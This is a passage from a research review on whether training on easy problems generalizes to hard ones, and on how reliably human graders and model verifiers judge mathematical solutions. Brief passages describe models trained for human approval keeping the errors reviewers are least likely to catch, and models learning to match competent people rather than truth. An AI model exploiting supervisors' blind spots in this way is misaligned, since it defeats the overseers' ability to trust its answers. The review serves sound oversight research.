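| Study | Main measure of difficulty | Training | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Human labels and counted features | Examples in the prompt, or light fine-tuning | Zero-shot, and training on hard problems |
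| Sun and colleagues | MATH levels | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | The model before reinforcement learning, and training on all levels |
| Ding and colleagues | Human solve rates or models' results | Fine-tuning | Training on a mixture |
| Kordi and colleagues | Models' results | Fine-tuning of all weights | Zero-shot |

Results on ARC's science questions can depend heavily on what easy training is compared with. Hase and colleagues report that easy examples recovered 96% to 100% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy after training on hard examples, depending on the measure of difficulty. Kordi and colleagues found almost no improvement from training at any level. Both results can be true. If a model scores 85% zero-shot and 91% after either kind of training, easy data recovers the whole gap. If another model already scores 91% zero-shot and stays there after either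 kind of training, neither adds anything. Kordi and colleagues did not measure how much training on problems from the same tenth of the difficulty range as the test problems would have helped, because they had no separate test problems from that tenth.

The second outcome is more likely in the later study because of the models it started with. Hase and colleagues mainly used a base model, which has only learned to continue text and gains a lot from a few examples of what to do. Kordi and colleagues used models already trained to follow instructions and answer questions. On GSM8K, their Qwen models generalized moderately well across difficulty levels, while their Llama models mostly did not. The problems, difficulty scores and training procedure were the same, so the choice of model matters.

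The training method probably matters too. Fine-tuning on about 100 problems can damage skills the model already has, whereas examples in a prompt leave its weights unchanged. When Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the solutions or answers supplied with MATH, every model got worse, so they had to replace many of the solutions with correct ones written by the models. A failure after fine-tuning may therefore reflect the style of the solutions as much as the difficulty of the problems.

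Light fine-tuning did not always cause such trouble. In the experiments by Hase and colleagues, it also recovered at least 70% of the gap on ARC, MMLU and StrategyQA, but it did worse on GSM8K.

None of these studies changed the difficulty measure, the training method and the model one at a time. The models and training methods seem to explain more of the disagreement than the choice between human and model-based difficulty measures. In a better test, researchers would take one set of problems, hold out some from each difficulty group for testing, and train base and instruction-following models on each group. They could then report accuracy on the same held-out problems zero-shot, after training on easy problems, and after training on hard ones.

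### The hard problems had reliable labels

All four teams had reliable answers to their hard problems, which Hase and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Some of these problems are not hard to label from scratch. The question about the robot and the hallway is a level 5 problem in MATH, but most adults with a calculator could solve it in a few minutes and check the conversion from seconds to hours even faster. Chess puzzles rated above 2000 are difficult for most players, but a free chess program can label them almost instantly.

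Hase and colleagues came closest to studying labelling itself in two further experiments, on cost and noise. In the first, they assumed that a hard example costs twice as much to label as an easy one, so a budget for 20 hard examples would cover 40 easy ones. At equal cost, easy data led to better results on hard questions more often than not.

They support the two-to-one cost ratio with the number of questions in their MMLU subset, which has 1,143 high-school questions and 603 college ones, a ratio of 1.9. But question counts don't measure hours or dollars. A dataset may have fewer college questions because its creators found fewer suitable exams or wanted a particular mix of subjects. Even if the cost ratio is right, much of the cost may come from writing or finding the questions. Someone who already has the questions and needs only labels would then save much less by choosing easy ones.

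In the second experiment, they mislabeled hard examples at twice the rate of easy ones. Easy data was the better choice once at least 10% of its labels, and so at least 20% of the hard labels, were wrong. They consider this ratio plausible because experts answer an estimated 89.8% of MMLU questions correctly, but at most 72% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

These accuracies imply error rates of about 10% and at least 28%, a ratio of 2.7 or more. But this compares two different datasets, not the high-school and college questions used in the experiment. The accuracies are also for experts solving the questions themselves, and may be a poor guide to how often experts err when they only judge a proposed solution.

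The kind of error matters as well as the rate. Burns and colleagues point out that a weak supervisor's mistakes depend on the example, which makes them much harder to deal with than errors spread evenly over the data. If people who label hard problems tend to make the same mistake, a model can learn it. An experiment that varies only the share of wrong labels may not show how damaging this is.

Hase and colleagues' conclusion is still sound as a conditional claim that a developer may be better off with easy data if hard labels are much more expensive or less accurate. Their experiments do not establish how often that condition holds in mathematics, or whether it holds more often for problems rated more difficult.

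### Drawing out what a model already knows

Hase and colleagues have a good reply to the complaint that their hard problems had known answers. They suggest that the easy examples draw out knowledge the model already gained from huge amounts of text, and that this works much the same way for easy and hard questions. They do not claim that ten easy examples teach a model college physics. Burns and colleagues similarly hope that a weak supervisor only needs to "elicit what the strong model already knows".

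On this view, the supervisor doesn't need to label hard problems. A few examples where right and wrong are clear may be enough to get the model to give correct answers in general. Researchers then use the known answers to the hard problems only to check whether this worked.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) strongly supports this reply. The researchers had a model generate its own labels for a task and searched for a consistent set in which each label was predictable from the others. They then fine-tuned the model on those labels. On GSM8K, this worked as well as training on known correct labels. They also used the method to help train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. It performed about as well on average as a version trained with human labels, though it did worse on mathematics and code.

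If a model can do this well with no outside labels, its success with easy labels is less surprising. That success is also harder to attribute to a special ability to generalize from easy problems to hard ones, because the easy labels may have contributed very little.

Given this reply, the practical finding still holds. A developer who wants to improve a model's answers in a subject it has already learned may not need an expensive set of labels for hard problems. But the reply doesn't apply to problems the model cannot solve. Sun and colleagues found that their models never reached a correct answer on many level 5 problems, even with very many attempts. Neither weighted voting nor a better prompt can select an answer the model never gives.

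High accuracy on the hard test problems also doesn't establish that the model would give true answers where people can't judge them. Easy training examples with correct labels fit at least two rules: "give the true answer" and "give the answer a competent person would give". If people can label the hard test problems reliably, both rules lead to the same answers there too, so high accuracy doesn't show which rule the model follows. The rules give different answers only where competent people are wrong or have no answer, and the tests leave out those cases.

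*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* includes one test that partly separates them. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, and the method matched training on correct labels there too. But the correct answers are also widely available in writing, so a model could have learned them from people better informed than average.

Burns and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their work. The text their models learned from contained many examples of people doing the same tasks well, which may have made the models' abilities unusually easy to draw out. A future model might learn something that no person has written down, and that could be harder to draw out. They tried to avoid this problem by using image models that had never seen labels. When trained on the imperfect labels of an older, weaker model, these models still outperformed it. They closed 42% to 58% of the gap between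 the older model's performance and the performance they reached when trained on correct labels. This result is encouraging, but the labels covered the same kinds of image as the test, so the experiment did not involve training on easy examples and testing on hard ones.

More recently, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods based on easy labels and methods without labels under less favourable conditions: training sets where another feature is more prominent than truth, training sets with unequal numbers of right and wrong examples, and tasks that are impossible for the model. Both kinds of method did significantly worse. All three conditions are likely in work that people cannot check. For example, supervisors may not know what share of a model's proofs are wrong or which problems it cannot solve, and the model may pick up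 on a confident style more easily than on correctness.

Another hope is that training on enough tasks with checkable answers will improve models on tasks without them. Bowkis and colleagues think better writing is a poor example of such generalization, because people can usually tell good writing from bad and so can supervise it directly.

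## How supervision hardness is measured, and what human graders show

Hase and colleagues had to assume how much more often people mislabel hard examples than easy ones. Researchers can instead measure this by giving judges solutions to assess and recording how often they are wrong, how often they disagree and how long they take. Several teams have made some of these measurements with mathematicians who graded proofs written by language models. Some of these graders took hours to check a proof, and graders often disagreed about how much of a problem a model had solved. But the main figures combine problems of all difficulties, so they don't help much in deciding whether harder problems are harder to supervise.

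### What researchers can count

Supervision hardness has several measurable parts, and a problem can be hard by one measure and easy by another. For example, a long calculation may take an hour to check but give graders nothing to disagree about.

| Measure | What researchers record | Must they know the right verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | Share of labels that are wrong | Yes |
| True positive rate (TPR) | Share of correct solutions that judges accept | Yes |
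| True negative rate (TNR) | Share of wrong solutions that judges reject | Yes |
| Locating the error | How often judges identify the first wrong step | Yes |
| Disagreement | How often two judges give the same solution different verdicts | No |
| Time | Minutes per solution | No |
| Expertise | How much worse less qualified judges do | Usually |

When nobody knows the right verdict, researchers can still record how much judges disagree and how long they take. Neither measure can safely replace counting errors, because judges can agree quickly and all be wrong.

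TPR and TNR need to be reported separately because overall accuracy can be misleading. If 90 out of 100 solutions are wrong, a judge who rejects everything is right 90% of the time. That judge has a TNR of 100% but a TPR of zero, so they identify none of the correct solutions.

A judge can also reject a wrong proof for a bad reason, so some researchers ask judges to identify the first wrong step. Suppose two judges reject a ten-step proof in which every step depends on the one before. One puts the first error at step 3 and the other at step 7. They agree on the verdict but would label steps 3 to 6 differently. Such disagreements matter when developers train a verifier on step labels, as Sun and colleagues did.

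### Errors that average out and errors that don't

If judges make mistakes independently, adding judges helps. Three judges who are each wrong 5% of the time will produce a wrong majority verdict in only

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007,

or 0.7% of cases. But if all three overlook the same flaws, and this affects 5% of solutions, the majority is wrong 5% of the time. A hundred judges with the same blind spot would do no better.

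Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute call a fuzzy task hard to supervise when human judgement of the output is "systematically flawed". Deciding whether a photograph shows a bus is fuzzy but easy to supervise, since people get it right even if they can't say exactly how. Their example of flawed judgement is the belief that light travels through a medium called the aether, which was so widely held among 19th-century physicists that polling more of them would not have corrected the mistake.

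Bowkis and colleagues class proofs as crisp tasks, so the definition does not strictly cover them. Still, graders with similar training may well make the same mistakes, such as accepting a familiar argument without checking that its conditions hold. Bowkis and colleagues also warn that training a model to win human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. A TNR measured on ordinary mistakes could therefore overstate how often the same judges would catch errors from a model trained to win their approval.

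Repeating a review has the same limitation as adding judges. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) scored solutions to 300 textbook problems by having a language model review each solution eight times, accepting it only if no review found a substantive error. Suppose, with invented figures, that each review catches 70% of flawed solutions and wrongly faults 5% of correct ones. If the reviews err independently, all eight will miss only about one flawed solution in 15,000, but the rule will also reject 34% of correct ones. If every review misses the same 30% of flawed solutions, the last seven catch nothing new. Adding reviews by the same model can't show which case is closer to the truth, which is a good reason to also calibrate the verifier against human judgement, as Fang and colleagues did.

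### When few solutions are correct, fewer acceptances are right

How far anyone can trust an accepted solution depends on the judge and on how many of the solutions were correct to begin with. If a share *q* of the solutions is correct, then

share of accepted solutions that are correct = *q* × TPR / (*q* × TPR + (1 − *q*) × (1 − TNR)).

If a judge with a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.7 grades 1,000 solutions, 800 of them correct, it accepts 760 correct solutions and 60 wrong ones, so 93% of its 820 acceptances are right. If only 100 of the 1,000 are correct, the same judge accepts 95 correct solutions and 270 wrong ones, so only 26% of its acceptances are right.

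The judge is no worse in the second case, but there are many more wrong solutions to accept by mistake. To get back to 93%, the judge would have to accept fewer than 1% of wrong solutions instead of 30%. Rejections are more trustworthy in the second case, where 99% of them are right, compared with 78% in the first.

Verifier gain is how much more often accepted solutions are correct than solutions taken without a verifier, which is the share above minus *q*. It can also be written as

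verifier gain = *q*(1 − *q*)(TPR + TNR − 1) / (*q* × TPR + (1 − *q*)(1 − TNR)).

A judge who accepts solutions at random has a TPR and TNR that add up to 1, so the gain is zero. For the judge in the example, it depends on the mix of solutions:

| Solutions that are correct | Acceptances that are right | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93% | 13 points |
| 50% | 76% | 26 points |
| 10% | 26% | 16 points |

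The gain is small at 80% because there is little left to improve, and at 10% because wrong solutions make up most of what the judge accepts. So a change in verifier gain between easy and hard problems does not by itself show that judging has become harder or easier.

Agreement between judges has the same problem. Two independent judges with these rates would agree on 90.5% of correct solutions but 58% of wrong ones. Overall, they would agree on 84% of solutions when 80% are correct, and on 61% when 10% are correct.

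Hard problems are usually ones where few attempts succeed, so accepted solutions to them tend to be less reliable, even if each solution is as easy to judge as a solution to an easy problem. This is a problem for anyone who relies on accepted solutions, but sampling solutions more carefully could reduce it without any improvement in the judges.

### Two and a half hours per solution

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports how long people took to grade 200 solutions step by step. Three language models wrote the solutions, to 80 problems from recent competitions such as the IMO and the Putnam. The 52 annotators, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, labelled all 1,860 steps. They marked a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, relied on an earlier mistake or used a theorem whose conditions did not hold. If a proof claimed that a second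 case was "similar" to the first, they had to check that it was. Three rounds of review followed to settle disagreements.

The annotators could use the official solutions, mathematical software, the internet and language models. Even so, they took an average of 90 minutes to grade a solution and 63 minutes to review it, and the longest solution took up to four hours. For 200 solutions, this comes to 510 hours, or about 16 minutes per step. Pandit and colleagues give a similar total of over 500 hours.

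IMO contestants also get an average of 90 minutes per problem (4.5 hours for three), so checking these solutions was not obviously quicker than solving the problems, at least for people who can solve them in the time allowed. The comparison is rough because many contestants fail to solve a problem in that time, and because labelling every step takes longer than deciding whether a proof is right.

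The average might have been higher if Pandit and colleagues had not filtered the solutions. Three solutions to each of 80 problems would make 240, but they dropped about 40, including some that consisted of a few long, dense steps and were probably slow to check.

Grading went faster in *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), a study of proofs from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. Forty-eight experts with PhD-level training spent over 1,000 hours on more than 1,300 proofs, or about 45 minutes per proof. That time includes second opinions, since two experts graded each problem where possible and a third settled disagreements.

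Any of several differences in the grading could explain the shorter time, so it doesn't show that course problems are easier to supervise than olympiad problems. These experts gave each proof a single score and marked where the errors were, while the annotators for *Hard2Verify* had to label every step and go through three reviews. The experts also graded only within the fields they published in.

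### How often experts agree

Mathematicians often gave different grades to the same solution to a research-level problem. In *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), the mathematician who wrote a problem normally grades the models' solutions, from 0 for no progress to 3 for a complete solution. To test how reliable this is, several people independently graded solutions to 43 of the problems, which gave 144 pairs of grades. The two grades matched exactly in 56.2% of pairs and were within one point of each other in 89.6%.

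Graders were within one point of each other about 90% of the time, which Schmitt and colleagues describe as high agreement. Two people who picked grades at random would be within one point 62.5% of the time and would match exactly 25% of the time. A one-point difference can also separate major progress from a complete proof, and a supervisor needs to know which of the two a solution is.

Graders also answered yes-or-no questions about each solution. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was faulty. Judging the reasoning seems much harder than judging the result, even for professional mathematicians.

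Some of the disagreement came from gaps in expertise. The second grader on a solution sometimes failed it because they did not know that a theorem it cited existed and applied. This lowers the TPR for a reason unrelated to the proof's quality. The problem's author is less likely to make that mistake. But the authors described 23 of the benchmark's 77 problems as open research questions, and may have no solution to compare with for those.

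Agreement was higher on competition problems, where judges had only to call a proof correct or incorrect. For Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, 13 former IMO contestants and finalists in their countries' IMO selection graded 5,062 proofs by language models. Two judges graded about 10% of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. If each judge is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

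(1 − *p*)² + *p*² = 0.904, so *p* ≈ 0.05.

Dekoninck and colleagues conclude from an agreement rate of 90.4% that each judge was wrong about 5% of the time, which assumes that the judges' mistakes were independent. If 4% of the proofs contained a flaw that every judge overlooked, the judges would agree about all of these, and the same agreement rate would mean that each judge was wrong about 9% of the time. Judges could also decline to grade proofs they found too convoluted, so the sample may leave out some of the proofs that were hardest to judge.

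Most disagreements arose because one judge had missed an error, which suggests that the judges were better at accepting correct proofs than at rejecting flawed ones. As an extreme case, suppose they never rejected a correct proof and each missed a share *m* of flawed ones. Judges rejected about 57% of the proofs in the corpus. A disagreement happens when one judge rejects a proof and the other misses the flaw, so

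2 × 0.57 × *m* = 0.096, and *m* ≈ 0.084.

Missing 8% of flawed proofs matters much more when most proofs are flawed. Judges accepted 92% of the best model's proofs on problems from the Irish olympiad, but only 18% on the IMO Shortlist, from which organisers choose the IMO's problems. If they missed the same 8.4% of flawed proofs in both, less than 1% of the accepted Irish proofs would be flawed, compared with about 42% of the accepted Shortlist proofs. If judges instead made mistakes equally often in both directions, the Shortlist figure would be about 24%. These estimates are rough because they assume that the double-graded proofs are typical and that the miss rate is constant. Still, they suggest that labels on the hardest problems can be very unreliable even when the overall error rate is low.

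Agreement can also be high because graders share a standard that differs from the written one. Gonzalez and colleagues told their experts to grade for general correctness, with a maximum score of 1, but the experts took off 0.5 to 0.75 when a model cited an advanced theorem in place of the central argument. In complex analysis, however, they often excused missing steps. Both habits are reasonable for a mathematics teacher, but two experts who share them can agree with each other while both depart from the instructions.

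### Looking for a breakdown by difficulty

The time and agreement figures in these studies combine easier and harder problems. The 90-minute average in *Hard2Verify* covers all 200 solutions, including some to national olympiad problems and some to IMO problems. The 90.4% agreement in *The Open Proof Corpus* covers all the double-graded proofs. Schmitt and colleagues divide agreement by type of question, and Gonzalez and colleagues divide their main results by branch of mathematics, neither of which measures difficulty.

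Dekoninck and colleagues sort some of their proofs by problem difficulty and find a larger share of incorrect proofs at higher levels. This shows that models more often fail to prove harder results, but it doesn't show whether judges find the proofs harder to assess.

Judges can agree on 90% of proofs overall whether or not agreement varies with difficulty. They might agree 90% of the time at every level, which would suggest that assigned levels are a poor guide to how hard a proof is to supervise. But if the hardest proofs make up 14% of the total, judges might agree on 60% of those and 95% of the rest, which would suggest that the levels are a useful guide.

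Some data already exist for testing whether graders agree less on harder problems. *The Open Proof Corpus* is public and records which competition each problem came from, so researchers could compare agreement on the IMO Shortlist with agreement on easier contests. Schmitt and colleagues fitted an IRT model that gives each problem a difficulty for language models. They found that graders agreed at least 80% of the time on half of the problems, and less than 60% of the time on about 6%. The test would be easy to run but unlikely to give a clear answer, because if the 144 pairs of grades were split into two equal groups, a gap of up to about 16 percentage points in exact agreement could easily be due to chance.

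Lower agreement on hard problems would also be ambiguous, because it may only reflect a larger share of wrong solutions. Researchers could avoid this by giving judges equal numbers of correct and flawed solutions at each difficulty level and reporting TPR, TNR and time separately for each. With 100 flawed solutions per level, a TNR of 70% would have a standard error of about 4.6 points, which is small enough to detect a large decline. Five levels with 100 correct and 100 flawed solutions each would require 1,000 solutions. At the pace of *Hard2Verify*, grading and reviewing them would take about 2,550 hours.

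## Whether model verifiers do worse on problems that are harder to solve

The studies of human graders do not show whether people make more mistakes on harder problems, but researchers have been able to test this in language models, which can judge hundreds of thousands of solutions. Models do worse at verifying solutions to harder math problems, mainly because they reject more correct ones. Whether they also accept more wrong ones depends on the verifier and on which model wrote the solution. But some of the figures that seem to link difficulty to verifier performance would look much the same if every solution were equally easy to judge.

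### More false rejections on hard problems

The most detailed evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who had 15 models each attempt 2,347 math problems 64 times. For each problem, they took eight of each model's attempts, four right and four wrong where the model had produced enough of both. Every model then judged attempts by all 15 without an answer key, writing out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The researchers ranked the problems by average pass rate and divided them into four equal groups.

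The share of correct solutions that verifiers accepted, the true positive rate (TPR), fell steadily from the easiest group of problems to the hardest in all the model families. The share of wrong solutions that they rejected, the true negative rate (TNR), showed no clear trend. The TPR was also higher on easier problems than on harder ones with a 235-billion-parameter verifier and with two differently worded prompts.

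The mix of generators makes the drop in TPR on hard problems more convincing. Weak models rarely solve the hardest problems, so strong models wrote most of the correct solutions in that group. Verifiers accept strong models' correct solutions slightly more often, so this mix should have raised the TPR on hard problems. The TPR also fell when the researchers examined a weak, a medium and a strong generator separately.

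Some of the false rejections may have been justified. Zhou and colleagues counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right, but a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Rejecting such a solution is arguably good judgment, but it lowers the verifier's TPR. If these solutions are more common on hard problems, the TPR will fall with difficulty even for a verifier that judges reasoning perfectly.

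### Solving the problem again

Verifiers often work out their own answer to a problem and reject a solution that disagrees with it. In one problem from MATH, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. After Alice's move, Bob's bag holds six balls, two of them the same colour. The bags match if Bob moves either of those two, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3.

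The 15 models solved this problem only 7.5% of the time on average. GPT-4o judged an attempt in which Qwen2.5-3B found the right answer. It accepted the count of six balls and two favourable choices, but it had calculated an answer of 1/5 and rejected the solution. Most people could follow the correct argument, so this problem's difficulty for models is also a poor guide to how hard its solution is for people to check.

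To find out how common this was, Zhou and colleagues took 5,000 correct solutions from each difficulty group and had GPT-4.1-mini examine GPT-4o's reasoning about them. The share of false rejections in which GPT-4.1-mini found a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution rose with difficulty, reaching 39.1% for hard problems. The researchers counted these mistakes only in false rejections, so the figure doesn't show how often GPT-4o made similar mistakes and still accepted a correct solution.

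Re-solving would also explain why the TNR changes so little. A verifier that accepts a solution only if it matches its own answer has a TPR equal to *s*, its probability of solving the problem. It accepts a wrong solution only if it makes a mistake that leads to the same wrong answer. If *m* is the chance that its own wrong answer matches the one it is judging, then

TNR = 1 − (1 − *s*)*m*.

If *m* = 0.2 and *s* falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the TPR falls from 0.9 to 0.3, but the TNR falls only from 0.98 to 0.86. A verifier that usually gets the problem wrong still rejects most wrong solutions, because its own wrong answer usually differs from theirs.

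Multiple-choice questions can test the re-solving explanation, because wrong answers coincide more often when there are few options. If a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one, it will reject every correct solution (a TPR of 0) and accept half of the wrong ones (a TNR of 0.5). Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is then 0.25, whereas guessing gives 0.5. Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracy below 0.5 on hard verbal reasoning questions, some of which had three options, but not in mathematics, where answers were open-ended. Re-solving predicts this difference, which is hard to explain otherwise.

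Solution length could produce part of the same pattern in mathematics. Suppose a verifier checks every step and wrongly faults 2% of correct steps. It will accept about 90% of correct five-step solutions (0.98⁵), but only about 67% of correct 20-step solutions (0.98²⁰). If harder problems have longer solutions, the TPR falls even if each step is no harder to judge. The extra false alarms also make the verifier reject more long wrong solutions, which keeps the TNR up. Zhou and colleagues did not compare solutions of equal length, so some of the fall in TPR may come from length.

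### Verifiers that reason at length

Most of the verifiers in this study explained their verdicts fairly briefly. Zhou and colleagues also tested two Qwen3 models in a mode that reasons at length before answering. On harder problems, these models again had a lower TPR, but they also had a lower TNR, meaning they made more false rejections and missed more errors. Two models from one family are a small sample, but leading models now also reason at length, so this result is probably a better guide to them than the flat TNR.

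Better solvers were generally better verifiers, but the strength of this relationship depended on problem difficulty. On math problems with an average pass rate of 40% to 50%, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the verifier's own pass rate. On harder problems, with an average pass rate of 10% to 30%, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 0.65.

Guessing gives 50% on a yes-or-no verdict but close to zero on an open-ended problem, so a judging score of 65% is not directly comparable to a pass rate of 30%. A fairer measure of judging is 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect judging. On this scale, a balanced accuracy of 0.65 becomes 0.30.

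The correction changes how two of the models compare. On problems with an average pass rate of 20% to 30%, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7, or 0.4 after correction. If Qwen3-32B had just solved each problem once and compared answers, its corrected score would have been

*s* − (1 − *s*)*m* = 0.6 − 0.4*m*.

This is at least 0.4 unless more than half of its wrong answers matched the wrong solutions it was judging. So reading the solutions gave Qwen3-32B no clear advantage over solving the problems again.

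Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both had pass rates close to 100% on the easiest problems, but their balanced accuracy as verifiers differed by about 0.1. If both had checked solutions by re-solving the problems, both would have judged almost perfectly. So at least one must have judged some solutions another way and missed mistakes it would not have made itself.

### Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to catch

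A verifier's accuracy can depend more on which model wrote the solution than on the problem. When Qwen2.5-72B judged wrong math solutions, it rejected 68% of those by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a stronger model.

For this comparison, Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, and drew one wrong solution per generator for each problem. Because the problems were the same for every generator, differences in difficulty cannot explain the gap. A few mistakes in the answer key could make the gap look larger, because a strong model's solution could be marked wrong when it was correct, and the verifier would be right to accept it. But a large share of the key would have to be wrong to explain a fall from 0.68 to 0.17.

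Weaker models tend to make mistakes that are easier to spot. One problem asks for the probability that two numbers, each chosen at random from the first six primes, have an even sum. The only even prime is 2, so the sum is even if both numbers are 2 or both are odd, which gives 1/36 + 25/36 = 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but later counted that case as even and got a probability of 1. Qwen2.5-72B caught the contradiction. When GPT-4.1-mini examined wrong solutions from all 15 models, it found fewer contradictions, basic errors and missing answers in the stronger models' solutions.

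Strong models rarely fail easy problems, so weak models wrote most of the wrong solutions in the easiest group. Weak models' mistakes are more obvious, which should have raised the TNR there, but it did not rise consistently. So for solutions by any single model, the TNR might be lower on easy problems than on hard ones.

Pandit and colleagues found a similar effect in their Hard2Verify benchmark. The three models that wrote the benchmark's solutions also served as verifiers, and all three most easily caught mistakes by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had their lowest TNR on solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

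### A verifier that accepts everything

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers on the 1,860 steps in their benchmark. They used a score that drops sharply if either rate is low:

score = 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR).

A verifier that accepts every step has a TNR of zero and so scores zero. GPT-5 scored 85.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.1%, Claude Sonnet 4 60.4% and GPT-4.1 24.7%. The weaker verifiers accepted nearly every step. GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy was 56.2%, which together with its score implies a TPR of about 98% and a TNR of about 14%.

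These verifiers mostly missed errors, whereas in the study by Zhou and colleagues, hard problems mainly led verifiers to reject correct solutions. One likely reason is that every problem in that study had a final answer that the verifier could compare with its own, while most problems in Hard2Verify ask for a proof or another open-ended response. Without an answer to compare, a verifier that cannot follow the argument may accept it.

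Pandit and colleagues also asked whether verifying is easier than solving. For each problem, they compared the share of steps a model got right with the share it judged correctly when checking its own solution. The share judged correctly was nearly always higher, which they took as grounds for optimism about verification.

A verifier that accepts every step agrees with the graders only on the correct steps, so its accuracy equals the share of steps that are correct. That is a low bar, because another verifier can beat it just by rejecting more wrong steps than correct ones.

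In the whole benchmark, 1,080 steps, or 58%, were correct. A verifier with GPT-4.1's rates would agree with the graders on

0.58 × 0.98 + 0.42 × 0.14 ≈ 0.63,

or 63% of steps. It would beat the solving figure by five percentage points while missing 86% of the errors. When most of a solution's steps are wrong, a verifier that rejects everything also passes the test.

The benchmark remains difficult for some newer models. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with GPT-5.4, which scored 85.3 with the original prompt, almost the same as GPT-5. With a more elaborate prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5. Claude Opus 4.6 found only 62.5% of the wrong steps.

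Three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b that pooled their findings beat the leading models other than GPT-5.4 by up to 12 points, although each copy alone scored below Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In contrast, Pandit and colleagues gained almost nothing from a majority vote among hurried judgements by the smaller gpt-oss-20b. This may be because a majority vote discards an error found by only one judge, whereas pooling lets the other judges consider it.

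These scores can't show an effect of difficulty, because all the problems come from very hard competitions. Pandit and colleagues compare their results with ProcessBench, an earlier benchmark with easier problems. A verifier with 72 billion parameters scored 78.3 for finding the first wrong step on ProcessBench, but 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Difficulty may explain part of the drop, but Hard2Verify also uses solutions by stronger models and has far more open-ended problems.

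### Comparing whole tasks

A verifier that accepts everything is also a useful baseline for comparisons between datasets. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine datasets, including grade-school word problems, the AIME, logic puzzles and science questions. Verifier accuracy tended to be higher on datasets where solver accuracy was higher, and the researchers concluded that tasks that are easy to solve tend to be easy to verify.

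Verifier accuracy would rise with solver accuracy even if every task were equally easy to verify. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions (its TPR) and rejects 50% of incorrect ones (its TNR) on every dataset. On a dataset where 90% of the solutions are correct, its accuracy is 90.5%. On one where 30% are correct, its accuracy is 63.5%. The accuracy differs only because the first dataset has a larger share of correct solutions.

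Verifier gain avoids this problem, since a verifier that accepts every solution has a gain of zero. Lu and colleagues found almost no relation between gain and solver accuracy when models judged their own solutions. When models judged other models' solutions, whether from the same family or a different one, gain was higher on easier tasks.

The second result is better evidence that easy tasks are easier to verify. But gain also depends on the share of correct solutions, so it can differ between tasks that are equally easy to verify. There were also only nine datasets, and the AIME did not fit the pattern. Lu and colleagues suggest that some models may have trained on similar problems. They found higher gains on mathematics and logic puzzles than on tasks that require recalling facts, so the kind of task may matter as much as its difficulty.

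Within mathematics, however, Zhou and colleagues found that using GPT-4o or the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as a verifier produced gains of at most about ten percentage points on both the easiest and the hardest problems. Easy problems left little room for improvement, and both verifiers judged hard ones poorly.

*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that breaks a solution into steps, has language models judge them, and either certifies the answer or declines to. On the 2025 AIME, 48.9% of initial answers were correct, compared with 94.7% of certified ones. On 100 MATH problems, the figures were 96.7% and 98.5%.

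Verification seems much more useful on the harder set, but the gain on MATH could not have exceeded 3.3 points. On the AIME, the system certified only 19 of 90 attempts, while 69 ended in execution errors and two in a recorded decision to decline. The certified answers may therefore be so accurate partly because the problems the system finished were easier. Gupta and colleagues warn that comparisons between benchmarks mix difficulty with differences in task and model.

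### Counting the work of checking

Harder problems might also take more work to check. In *AMTFV* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a language model checks an answer by sending calculations to mathematical software. *AMTFV* measured a problem's difficulty as the share of seven model configurations whose first answer was wrong. Across 170 competition problems, difficulty had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the number of calls to the software.

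Much of this correlation could come from how the system works. It stops if it accepts the first answer; otherwise it tries to correct the answer and checks again, for up to three rounds. The count includes calls from every round, so problems with more wrong first answers tend to need more calls, even if each check takes the same amount of work.

For example, suppose each check takes two calls, and the system accepts every correct first answer but never corrects a wrong one. A correct first answer then takes two calls and a wrong one takes six. The average number of calls would rise linearly with the share of wrong first answers, giving a correlation of 1 between difficulty and calls. A fairer measure would count only the calls in the first round and analyze correct and wrong answers separately.

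The amount of computation may also be a poor guide to how hard an answer is to judge. One of the problems asks for a sum of 9,216 fractional parts, one for each pair of whole numbers *a* and *n* from 1 to 96:

Σ {*aⁿ* / 97}, rounded to the nearest whole number.

The first answer was 4,608, based on a false assumption about the remainders when *aⁿ* is divided by 97. Zou and colleagues report that two other checking systems accepted this answer. Their own system solved the problem again by a reliable method, using software to calculate the whole sum exactly, and got 4,529.

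### Grading with a reference solution

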